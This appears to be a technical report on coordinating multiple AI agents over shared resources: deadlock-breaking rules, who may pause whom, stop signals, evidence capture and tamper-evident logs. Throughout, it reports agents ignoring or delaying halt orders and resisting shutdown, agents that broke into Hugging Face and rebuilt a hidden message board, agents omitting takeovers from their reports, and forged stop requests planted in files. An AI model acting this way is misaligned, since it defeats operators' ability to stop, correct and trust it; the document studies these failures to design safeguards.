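*Two Phase Locking* says that a database choosing which transaction to cancel should consider how much work each has done, how much work undoing it would take, and how much remains. Canceling an agent can waste a lot of work. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a coding session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens (the small units of text a model processes), and an agent that fails partway typically can't recover. Timing also affects how much is lost, and Maestro interrupts background work only between calls to the model.

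This rule wastes the least work in any single dispute, but it discourages teams from building agents that save progress regularly. Those agents lose little work when interrupted, so they pause every time, while agents that never save progress win every dispute. An agent that reports how much work it would lose could also exaggerate the amount. The textbook suggests counting how often a task has already lost, which at least prevents the same task from losing forever. The rule also ignores importance, so it would make an urgent security fix wait if the fix had not started yet and had almost no work to lose.

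### The task whose next step is irreversible yields

If one agent is about to send a payment and the other is about to edit a draft, holding the payment leaves more options open. CoAgent applies a version of this rule. Before acting, most of its tools save whatever they would need to undo the action, such as a copy of a database they are about to delete. Emails and payments can't be undone this way, so the software refuses them until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

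If the agent whose step is irreversible must pause, each agent has an incentive to describe its own step as reversible. Tool developers should therefore label the steps, though an agent might still get the same effect through an unlabeled tool. The rule fails when waiting is itself irreversible, as with a payment due in five minutes, and it doesn't settle which agent pauses when both are about to do something permanent.

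### Wait-die and wound-wait

All these rules get harder to apply when each agent holds something the other needs. Suppose Task 1 starts at 9:00 and Task 2 at 9:05, and both need the customers table and the invoices table. Task 1 locks customers and Task 2 locks invoices. Task 2 then asks for customers, and Task 1 asks for invoices. If each waits for the other, they are in a deadlock and neither will ever finish.

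A rule that the newcomer yields doesn't help here, because each task reached one table first and the other second. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis solved this in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems* (1978, reprinted 2009) by comparing the ages of the tasks. Each task gets a timestamp when it starts, and the lock manager applies one of two rules whenever a task requests a lock that another task holds.

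| Who asks | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| The older task asks for a lock the younger holds | The older task waits | The lock manager cancels the younger task |
| The younger task asks for a lock the older holds | The lock manager cancels the younger task | The younger task waits |

The names describe the possible outcomes when a task requests a lock that another task holds. Under wait-die, the requesting task either waits or is cancelled ("dies"). Under wound-wait, it either cancels ("wounds") the holder or waits. Cancelling a task means undoing its changes, releasing its locks and restarting it later.

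Under wait-die, the example goes as follows:

1. Task 1 holds customers, and Task 2 holds invoices.
2. Task 2 asks for customers. It is younger than the holder, so the lock manager cancels it and releases invoices.
3. Task 1 asks for invoices, gets the lock and finishes.
4. Task 2 restarts, keeping its 9:05 timestamp.

Under wound-wait, the steps are:

1. Task 1 holds customers, and Task 2 holds invoices.
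2. Task 2 asks for customers. It is younger, so it waits, still holding invoices.
3. Task 1 asks for invoices. It is older, so the lock manager cancels Task 2 and gives the lock to Task 1.
4. Task 1 finishes, and Task 2 restarts with its 9:05 timestamp.

Lecture slides from Colgate University work through the same sequence under both schemes. Wait-die aborts Task 2 because it requested something an older task held, while wound-wait aborts it because it held something an older task requested.

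A deadlock occurs only when tasks form a circle, each waiting for the next. Under wait-die, a task waits only for younger tasks, so each task in the circle would have to be older than the next. The first task would therefore have to be older than itself, which is impossible. Under wound-wait, a task waits only for older tasks, so the first task would have to be younger than itself, which is also impossible.

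Neither rule lets a task starve, provided a cancelled task keeps its original timestamp when it restarts. Both rules cancel only the younger of two tasks, so the oldest task in the system is never cancelled. When it finishes, the next oldest takes its place, and every task eventually becomes the oldest. A task that got a new timestamp at each restart might always be the younger one and be cancelled repeatedly. The Linux kernel document *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design* requires the same precaution, and Spanner, which uses wound-wait, raises a transaction's lock priority each time the transaction has to retry.

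These guarantees assume that every task eventually finishes and that the lock manager records every wait. Agents can break the first assumption by looping indefinitely while holding a lock, and the second by holding a lock while waiting for a colleague's approval or another agent's message.

According to the Linux documentation, wound-wait usually cancels fewer tasks than wait-die, but recovering from each cancellation takes more work. Wound-wait can also cancel a task that has almost finished, whereas wait-die never cancels one that already has all its locks. Wound-wait also needs a reliable way to stop a running task. This is a serious requirement for agents, and wait-die is the safer choice when they can't be stopped reliably.

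Under wound-wait, an older task only requests a lock. The lock manager compares the two tasks' timestamps, which neither task set, and cancels the younger one. Google Cloud describes Spanner as letting older transactions abort younger ones, but the older task can't choose which task to cancel or cancel one for any other reason, and it needs no access to the younger task's account. The younger task keeps its permissions and its place in line. A policy can therefore use priority to decide which agent's work stops without giving any agent the power to stop another.

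These rules need one change for agents. A database can undo a cancelled transaction completely, but Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent's actions may already have taken effect in the outside world. Pausing the losing agent and keeping its work will often be preferable, but if the agent also keeps its locks, the deadlock remains. The paused agent has to leave the contested resource in a usable state, release it, and check what has changed before continuing.

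### How often agents deadlock

Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of tasks to conflict and ran each pair ten times. With ordinary locks, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run. Each agent began by reading widely, which gave it read locks on much of the system, and then requested a write lock on something the other had read. With the resulting cancellations and restarts, the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have if the agents had run one at a time. With no coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly.

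CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns. It notifies an agent when something the agent relied on has changed and lets it repair its own work, but in five of the 100 runs an agent wrongly judged that a change didn't matter. Taking turns is a reasonable policy for two agents in direct conflict, and that speedup will seldom justify the risk of such an error in data such as a payments table.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the "dining philosophers", a classic deadlock puzzle. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When all five agents acted simultaneously, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in 13%, although the samples were too small to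 distinguish this rate from GPT-5.2's. Five copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which can cause deadlock.

Caution did not solve the problem either. Even when the agents moved one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to finish in 60% of runs because it kept choosing to wait. These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than what lowered them. Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when its instructions told it to wait a random turn or two before reaching for a fork, and also when even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. One round of messages before each move only lowered the rate to 87%, but three rounds lowered it to zero. Each of these zeros comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 16%.

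### Breaking deadlocks and endless yielding

A system that allows deadlocks needs a way to find them. The precise method is to keep a graph of which agent is waiting for which and search it for cycles. *SyncPlan* (2026) does this continuously for a team of game-playing agents and makes a new plan when it finds a cycle. The search is usually easy, since more than 90% of deadlocks in typical databases involve only two transactions, according to *Two Phase Locking*. Detection is less reliable across several machines, where outdated information on one machine may lead the system to detect a deadlock that has already ended and cancel a task unnecessarily.

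A time limit is cruder but also works when nobody can see the whole graph. If an agent waits too long, the software treats this as a deadlock and makes the agent release what it holds. The limit has to suit the work. AgentRM treats a step as dead after it hangs for 30 seconds, which would be far too short for an agent waiting on a 40-minute migration. Too short a limit repeats the mistake of Gas Town's Deacon, which killed workers that had not stalled.

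Agents can also stay busy without making progress, a condition engineers call livelock. Suppose two agents both claim a server, notice the conflict, withdraw, and try again after exactly 60 seconds. They will collide again every minute. Random delays fix this. If each agent picks one of ten delays at random before each retry, they choose the same one 10% of the time, and do so three times in a row 0.1% of the time.

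Random delays don't help when each agent's change makes the other's result wrong. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Each time one acts, the other must recalculate, so the numbers shrink forever. The solution is to fix an order in advance and send corrections in only one direction. If both numbers start at 8, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y. The second then sets y to 2, and both are done.

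### Who pauses in the orders database

At 14:10, agent A's migration has 30 minutes left and agent B tries to restart the server. The database's lock manager can't resolve this conflict because it only arbitrates between transactions, and a restart isn't a transaction. The enforcement layer therefore needs a lock on the whole server and must treat the restart as a request for that lock. The rules for choosing which agent pauses then give different answers.

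| Rule | Routine upgrade | Upgrade closing a hole under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer yields | B | B |
| Both pause | A and B | A and B |
| Lower priority yields | B, if migrations outrank maintenance | A |
| Cheaper to interrupt yields | B, which has not started | B |
| Irreversible step yields | B, if a restart would ruin the table; A, if it is about to delete the old data | The same |
| Wait-die | B gives up and retries | The same |
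| Wound-wait | B waits | The same |

For a routine upgrade, most of the rules favour A. In an emergency, only the priority rule reliably gets the server patched, because the two database rules, wait-die and wound-wait, don't take urgency into account. Their results also depend on how a task's age is measured. If B first asked for the restart at 13:30, gave way to another job and kept its timestamp, it would now be older than A. B would then wait for the migration to finish under wait-die, while under wound-wait the lock manager would cancel the migration. An agent could exploit this by registering tasks long before it needs them, so a task's age should be measured from when it first asks for a resource it is ready to use.

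A combination of rules works reasonably well here, though no single rule is good enough. By default, the newcomer waits and keeps its place in the queue. The principals write a short list of exceptions in advance for tasks that can go first, such as patches for security holes under attack. The disruption caused by stopping the incumbent affects when it stops, but not which agent stops. Until the conflict is over, the enforcement layer holds any irreversible step that the principals haven't listed as an exception. Under this policy, a routine upgrade waits until 14:40. If the upgrade is urgent, A stops at the next point where the table is usable, and B restarts the server then.

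## Making a pause take effect

Besides deciding which agent should wait, a policy must say who can trigger the pause and what will stop the agent, because agents often keep going after being told to stop.

### Who may pause whom

An agent could have up to three rights: to pause itself, to request that another agent be paused, and to trigger a pause that the enforcement layer carries out.

Every agent should be able to pause itself. A needless pause mostly harms the agent's own principal, unless the agent is holding something that others need. Putting a lease on whatever the agent holds limits that problem.

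Any agent whose work is at risk should be able to request a pause. It should send the request, with reasons, to the enforcement layer or the arbiter rather than to the other agent, because an agent that takes orders from its peers will also take them from an attacker posing as one. The requester also needs a quick acknowledgement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of emergency stops, describes smoke filling a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station in 2013. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track, although the alarm had worked. An agent that gets no reply may also try to get the pause another way.

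Only the people responsible for the resource, and software that applies conditions they wrote in advance, should be allowed to trigger a pause. An agent's action may meet one of these conditions, as when an older task requests a lock under wound-wait, but the agent should not choose which agent to pause.

California's oil refineries divide authority in much the same way. Perez explains that after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state gave every employee the right to recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. The California Legislature's analysis of bill SB 966 lists both rights, along with the right to refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm. The person who notices a danger often doesn't know how to shut the unit down safely. Similarly, an agent may see that another job threatens its own but not know what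 stopping that job would leave behind.

### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest way to pause an agent is to tell it to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this in June with the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server sends to agents using it. The signal works only if the agent complies, as with robots.txt, the file in which websites list pages that search engines should not crawl.

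In the access test, agents had to check the free disk space on a server whose login banner said it was closed to AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama-3.3-70B registered the banner in only three runs and never withdrew. Milder signals had no measurable effect. Agents told to slow down sent about as many commands as usual, and no agent passed an advisory warning on to its operator in 100 runs.

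Stopping agents partway through a task was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini began a server health check and received an order to halt after their first or second command. They didn't stop in any of 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining check. In half the runs, the order came at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it came as a message in the conversation, and they acknowledged it every time, but only after finishing the check.

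In the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%). It had been the least compliant of the four models that reliably read the login banner, so an agent's compliance at login is a poor guide to whether it will stop later. The samples are small, and only a few harmless commands remained in the health check. Some agents may have been finishing the task, and might have responded differently to an order to halt a dangerous one.

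### Tests on newer models

These models were already old in June. In October, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones. It inserted a stop request partway through recordings of agents at work and examined the model's next response. In the main runs, the model could use the software to verify from the request's digital signature whether the authorised operator had sent it. These runs produced 63,000 responses across three collections of programming tasks.

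In another test, the researchers hid forged stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. These runs had no signature check, and stopping was the wrong response. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop for a genuine request, signature check available | Failed to stop for a genuine request, no signature check | Stopped for a forged request |
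|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Newer models obey halt requests much more often than the 2024 models that ignored every one. The signature check seems to matter a great deal. Without it, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but resisted almost every forgery, while Gemini obeyed most requests of both kinds. A policy that relies on asking agents to stop should give them a way to verify who is asking.

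Models sometimes keep working even after a stop request has been verified. In recorded sessions from real developers, models failed to stop only 1.4% of the time, but 60.8% of those failures came after the software had confirmed the signature. Some models delayed stopping so they could finish their work. Kimi K3 verified one request, then postponed stopping because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On Terminal-Bench, most models that didn't comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for more time. The enforcement layer should therefore check that an agent has stopped acting, rather than assume it has paused because it didn't refuse.

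Biyani and colleagues recorded responses without carrying out the agents' commands, so the study can't show whether an agent that agreed to stop would have stayed stopped. The requests also asked agents to end the task permanently. Agents may accept a pause more readily because they can still finish later, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Instructions given in advance also vary in how much they help. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs to finish some maths problems. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. According to Perez, most models in that experiment resisted more when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt,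 which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when they put it in the user's message.

### Stopping an agent from outside

Alternatively, the enforcement layer can stop the agent. Munirathinam built an interceptor that scanned the result of every command for the halt signal and ended the agent's run as soon as it appeared. It stopped 120 of 120 runs across six models. When the agents decided for themselves whether to stop on the same simulated task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. The interceptor's design guaranteed its perfect score, because the agent never got another turn after the signal arrived. The score shows that the software worked with six models' ways of issuing commands, but it does not measure their willingness to stop.

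A serious weakness of the interceptor is that it triggers on text in a command's results, so an attacker could stop the agent by planting the signal in a file the agent reads. The study found no false alarms in 60 runs, but none of those runs included output designed to fool the interceptor. A pause signal should travel through a channel that the agent's tools can't write to, and the enforcement layer should verify its sender.

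One simple way to make a pause take effect is a stop flag that the software checks before each action. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends keeping the flag outside the agent so that the agent can't reset it. Hemingway also advises that such controls fail closed, meaning that the agent stops if the control fails. In the paper's first code example, though, the agent continues if the flag is missing. Perez quotes a safer railway rule from 1898, which required a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no signal to assume danger.

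Even a reliable flag only blocks new actions. If agent A has already started a database job that rewrites a million rows, the job will keep running after A has stopped. Helper agents and scheduled jobs that A started may also continue. A pause therefore has to cover everything A has started, and the enforcement layer needs a record of that work to stop it.

### Safe stopping points

A safe stopping point is a moment when an agent can stop and leave the system usable for as long as the pause lasts. Process plants need such points because an abrupt halt can let heat and pressure escape. Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish cutting power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

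If agent A's migration stops partway, the database either undoes the work or keeps a half-converted table. Either can be worse than letting the migration finish. Undoing the work at 14:35 would throw away 35 minutes of work to save five minutes, and on some databases undoing the changes takes about as long as making them. With a half-converted table, the ordering software may fail on the old rows or the new ones.

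The payments team could avoid most of this by designing the migration so that it can be interrupted. If the table has four million rows, A could add new columns beside the old ones and fill them in 40 batches of 100,000 rows, one batch a minute, saving each batch as it goes. The ordering software would keep using the old columns until the last batch was in place. If told to pause, A could finish its current batch in less than a minute, stop, and later resume at the next one. The only irreversible step would be deleting the old columns, which A could put off.

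Policies should require long tasks to declare their safe stopping points and the longest gap between them. The enforcement layer would normally wait for the next stopping point before pausing the agent. It should stop the agent immediately only if continuing would do more damage than leaving the job half-finished, as when an attacker is using the agent to copy customer data.

A stopping point also has to stay safe. Perez describes the oil train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. The engineer had parked it on a slope with too few hand brakes set, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. After a fire, firefighters shut down that locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A paused agent may likewise have been doing work that kept the system safe, such as deleting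 temporary files before they filled a disk. Someone has to take over that work before the pause begins.

### Pausing the agent or freezing the resource

A pause is suitable when everyone knows which agent should wait. The other agent and customers can continue in the meantime. The pause fails if an unknown third agent is also changing the resource, or if the paused agent has helpers that the pause doesn't cover.

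A freeze applies to every agent, so it is useful when changes keep appearing and nobody can trace them. Agents can still do unrelated work. But freezing the orders table would stop customers from ordering and block repairs, and it could interrupt A's migration halfway through a batch. The policy should freeze as little as possible, for example by blocking changes to the table's structure while still accepting new orders. If repairs are necessary, the arbiter can briefly lift the freeze for one named agent or engineer while the others stay paused.

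### Leases and fencing tokens

When a paused agent resumes, it may still act on a lease that expired during the pause. Engineers prevent this with a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lease service grants a lease on the resource. The agent sends its number with every write, and the resource rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has recorded.

In this example, agent A has a 15-minute lease on the orders table, and agent C also needs to change it.

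1. At 14:00, the lease service grants A the lease until 14:15, with token 33.
2. At 14:08, the enforcement layer pauses A just before it sends a batch of changes.
3. At 14:15, the lease ends because A has not renewed it.
4. At 14:16, the service grants C a lease with token 34. C changes some rows, and the database records 34 as the highest token.
5. At 14:25, A resumes where it left off and sends its old batch with token 33.
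6. The database sees that 33 is lower than 34 and rejects the batch.
7. A requests a new lease, waits for C to finish, receives token 35 and rereads the table before changing anything.

Without tokens, the database would accept A's batch in step 5 and overwrite C's work. Having A check the time before each write would not prevent this, because the pause could come between the check and the write.

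The example works only because C wrote to the database before A resumed. If C had received token 34 but not yet used it, the database would still have 33 as its highest number and would accept A's batch. To prevent this, the lease service should send the database the new number before granting the lease. The resource must also check tokens, which many outside services don't do. An email provider will send a paused agent's old message regardless of its token, so the enforcement layer has to check the token before forwarding such requests.

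The policy must also set the lease length. A short lease frees the resource sooner if its holder fails, but it needs more renewals. If the agent's software renews the lease automatically, an agent stuck in a loop can hold it forever. Renewal should depend on evidence of progress, such as another completed batch.

### When each agent would wait but the group does not

Two agents that each accept a pause when working alone may not accept one when they are in conflict. The argument starts with *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting is worth +1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and decides correctly, waiting is worth +5 on average, because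 the person approves the good action and blocks the bad one. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to accept correction.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to two agents and a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In its example, each agent controls an advertising campaign and can launch it, scrap it or wait for a marketing manager's decision. Launching overrides the manager's off switch. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each cell shows agent 1's expected result, then agent 2's.

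| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting to launching, by 0.49 to 0.48. Agent 2 also prefers to wait if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent accepts correction when the other has no campaign to run. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 prefers to launch too, by −0.10 to −0.18, and if agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch, by 0.10 to 0.03. Both therefore launch, although each expects a better result if both wait (0.39 and 0.40). An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

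The numbers in this example are close, but Agrawal and colleagues found the same failure with several other ways of combining the agents' results. It doesn't occur when the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, because one agent's choice then doesn't affect what the other gains by waiting. Conflicts over a resource are rarely like that, since one agent's success often ruins the other's work. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues describes a case closer to a race, involving two countries' cyber-defence agents. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but an agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2.

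This is a mathematical result, and nobody has shown how often real agents reason this way. The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and can override the person. A policy can remove the last condition by having the enforcement layer hold both agents' contested actions until the arbiter decides. The layer should also tell each agent that the other is on hold, so neither has a reason to move first.

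Groups of agents can be hard to stop for other reasons too. Anderson reports that at least one of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". OpenAI had earlier cleared the agents' message board without realising what it was, but the agents eventually set it up again.

### How stock exchanges pause trading

US stock exchanges have paused everyone at once for decades, under thresholds that they publish in advance.

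| Trigger | Pause |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes, all stocks |
| It falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes, all stocks |
| It falls 20% at any time in the trading day | Rest of the day, all stocks |
| One stock stays at the edge of its permitted price band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, that stock |

The 7% and 13% pauses can each happen only once a day. The 7% rule halted the market on four days in March 2020. The band for a single stock is based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, it is generally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others, with wider bands for cheaper stocks and for some stocks near the close. The listing exchange can extend the five-minute pause, and it reopens trading with an auction that matches buyers and sellers at a single price.

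A policy for agents can copy several of these features. The exchange measures the trigger itself, so no trader has to make a case against another. The pause has a fixed length, and everyone knows how trading will restart. For the orders database, the enforcement layer might pause all structural changes for five minutes whenever more than 5% of customer orders fail within a minute. The right numbers would depend on the normal failure rate.

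Published thresholds can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% move in its main share index and a full-day closure after 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and many observers blamed investors for selling early to avoid being locked in. Regulators dropped the system within a week. Agents that can predict a pause might hurry to finish risky changes, so the enforcement layer should hold irreversible steps well before the threshold.

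### Pauses used as a weapon

Anyone who can pause an agent can also obstruct it. An attacker may forge a request, as in the test where Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Perez describes a worse case, in which a stranger changed only a display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative rights. Signed requests prevent simple forgeries, but they don't stop a legitimate team from repeatedly pausing a rival's agent to get its own work done first.

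Limiting the number of pauses and making each one expire restricts the damage they can do. If each team may pause others' work on a resource twice a day, for ten minutes each time, one team can hold up the others for at most 20 minutes a day. The limit has to apply to the team, because with a limit per agent, a team with 50 agents could hold up the others for 1,000 minutes a day, or nearly 17 hours.

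Letting a pause expire is risky if an attacker may control the paused agent, because the attacker gets the agent back after ten minutes. The resource's owner or the security team should be able to extend the pause, but the requester should not.

A penalty for requesting a pause discourages unnecessary requests. Railways have long fined passengers for pulling the alarm without good reason, although one British operator still counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. A fine won't deter an agent, so the penalty must fall on its task or its principal. The simplest penalty is to pause the requester's own work on the resource for the same period. This removes most of the advantage of stopping a rival, but it does little to deter an agent with nothing urgent to do.

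If making a request is too burdensome, agents and teams may not report real danger. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Anyone who makes a request in good faith should therefore face no more than a short wait, even if the request turns out to be mistaken. If a team's requests repeatedly prove groundless, the arbiter can reduce its daily allowance. Urgent security patches should go through the principals' list of exceptions so that they don't depend on the allowance.

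## Preserving evidence before anything is changed

A pause gives an arbiter time to find out what happened, but it doesn't preserve the evidence. Some records expire within minutes, and a repair can destroy others. For example, restarting a server to clear an error erases the list of which agent held which lock. A policy should specify what to copy before any repair begins, in what order, and who copies it.

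### What an arbiter needs to know

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| What were each agent's instructions? | The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any later messages, with sender and time |
| Was each agent allowed to do what it did? | Its permissions at the moment of the conflict, and the delegation chain behind them |
| What did each agent do, and in what order? | Every command, with its result and a sequence number |
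| What did each agent know about the other? | Messages between the agents, and whatever each one read before acting |
| What changed? | The contested resource before the conflict and after it |

Permissions need a separate copy because administrators often change them as soon as trouble starts, and the system may then show only the new ones. The record of what an agent read is easy to overlook, but it is needed to judge the agent's actions. Deleting a lock after reading that it was still in use is worse than deleting it in reliance on an out-of-date status page, although the commands may be identical.

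The state of the resource before the conflict is often the hardest evidence to get, because nobody knows a conflict is coming. Regular backups help, and so does an enforcement layer that saves a copy before every destructive command. With the starting state and a full list of actions, an arbiter can also replay the disputed ones later.

Agents can leave messages anywhere that one can write and another can read. Anderson reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face built their message board out of file names in an internal package manager, a system for distributing software components. OpenAI cleared the board before anyone noticed it, so unless a backup survived, the original messages were gone before investigators knew to look for them. Clean-up jobs on shared systems should therefore move files to a holding area for a few weeks before deleting them.

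### What disappears first

Digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, has a standard order of work. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), Brezinski and Killalea (2002) tell investigators to start with the most volatile evidence, which will vanish soonest. The textbook *Digital Forensics and Incident Response* lists the guidelines' order as the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the table of running processes, temporary files, disks, and finally logs on other machines.

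Nobody needs processor registers to settle a dispute between agents, but the principle carries over well:

1. Open connections, locks, running commands and the processes each agent has started.
2. Each agent's working memory.
3. Messages waiting in queues, and temporary files.
4. Permissions, delegation chains and a list of the tokens in use.
5. The contested resource.
6. Logs and backups on other machines, which mainly need protection from automatic deletion.

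Permissions are fourth here because people are likely to change them during a dispute. In a purely technical order they would come later, since they are stored on disk.

Brezinski and Killalea also recommend automating the procedure where possible and testing it before a crisis. They want investigators to work step by step on each machine, though a team can work on several machines in parallel. Automation matters even more with agents, which can issue several commands while an engineer is still logging in. The enforcement layer should copy the evidence as part of the pause, because an agent involved in the dispute could choose what to leave out.

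Most conflicts don't need all six steps. When the newcomer waits and nobody complains, the ordinary log is enough. Full capture makes sense if someone alleges misconduct, if an attacker may be involved, or if the next action would erase evidence, as a restart would.

### Killing an agent or pausing it

A language model keeps no memory between calls. The harness stores the instructions, commands, results and recorded reasoning, and sends them to the model each time it needs the next step. This text is the agent's working memory. Some harnesses save it to disk as they go, but others hold it only in RAM.

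In the second case, killing the agent destroys it, because the operating system reclaims the agent's memory for other programs. When the agent's connection to the database drops, the database undoes its unfinished transaction and releases its locks, so the evidence of which locks it held disappears too.

When the operating system pauses a process, the process stops running but its memory stays in place. The enforcement layer can then take a snapshot, a copy of the machine's memory and disk at one moment. It should do this quickly, because a database may close a connection that stays idle for too long.

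Snapshots of two machines can also contradict each other. Suppose the enforcement layer copies agent A's machine at 14:10:05 and agent B's at 14:10:20, and A sends B a message in between. B's copy will contain the message, but A's copy will have no record of sending it. The enforcement layer can prevent this by holding all traffic between the two machines until both copies are complete.

Part of the record may be unavailable because some companies that host models return only a summary of the model's reasoning. An organisation that wants the original reasoning has to arrange access in its contract.

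### Logs that agents can't rewrite

An agent with administrator rights on a server can usually edit the logs stored there. The enforcement layer should therefore write to an append-only log on separate storage, where records can be added but not changed or deleted.

Linked hashes expose tampering if someone gets round that protection. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. The code for each record covers the record itself and the code before it:

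H_n = hash(record_n + H_{n−1})

Suppose record 1 says that A locked the orders table, record 2 that B deleted the lock, and record 3 that B restarted the server. If someone rewrites record 2 to say that A released the lock, the codes for records 2 and 3 no longer match their contents. If the forger recalculated both codes, the last one would differ from the original, and anyone who had kept a copy of the original code would notice.

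In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a log of this kind in a simulated world where agents move around and use objects. They deleted, duplicated, swapped and altered records, and cut off the ends of logs. With a separately kept copy of the end record, their checker caught all 1,332 corruptions. Without that copy, the checker accepted all 144 logs that they had cut off after a complete step, because a log that stops early is still internally consistent. In 12 further tests, they altered a record and recalculated the codes, and only the comparison with the original exposed the forgery.

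The copy of the latest hash must therefore be kept where nobody who controls the log can reach it. If the enforcement layer sends it to both principals every minute, a forger can rewrite at most about a minute of history. Linked hashes can't reveal that a record was false when it was written, or that the software never recorded an action.

### Who acted first

The same requests can produce different outcomes depending on their order. Chen and colleagues gave six simulated agents a fixed set of moves and tried all 720 orders. When the software carried out the moves one at a time, agents competing for the same place ended up in one of four arrangements, depending on the order, and a line of agents shuffling forward ended up in one of six. A rule that the newcomer yields therefore depends on a reliable record of who came first.

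Timestamps from different machines don't reliably show which agent acted first. Suppose A's machine records a request at 14:10:03 and B's machine records a rival request at 14:10:01. B seems to have acted first, but if A's clock is three seconds fast, A did. Synchronising the clocks reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to change its machine's clock.

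It is better to have one component number the requests as they arrive than to rely on clocks. If the enforcement layer numbers every request for the orders table, request 4,107 arrived before request 4,108, whatever the clocks show. A slow network may still delay a request that an agent sent first, so the policy should state that the order of arrival counts.

When actions don't pass through a common component, messages can still establish their order, because an agent can't receive a message before another has sent it. A Lamport clock uses this fact. Each machine keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and attaches the count to every message it sends. A machine that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own count and the message's count.

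Suppose A's counter is at 7 and B's is at 4 when A sends B a notice that a migration is running. When the notice arrives, B's counter jumps to 8. If B's restart command is numbered 9, B issued it after receiving the notice, and if it is numbered 5, B issued it before. This order is often more useful to an arbiter than the exact time, because it shows whether B could have known about the migration. When no chain of messages connects two actions, the numbers don't show which came first, and the policy needs a tie-break.

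### What an agent's own account is worth

An agent's account of its own behaviour may be wrong or incomplete. In ClashBench, agents left 31.9% of deliberate takeovers out of their final message. An arbiter should therefore give the most weight to records from software that no agent controls, such as the database's log.

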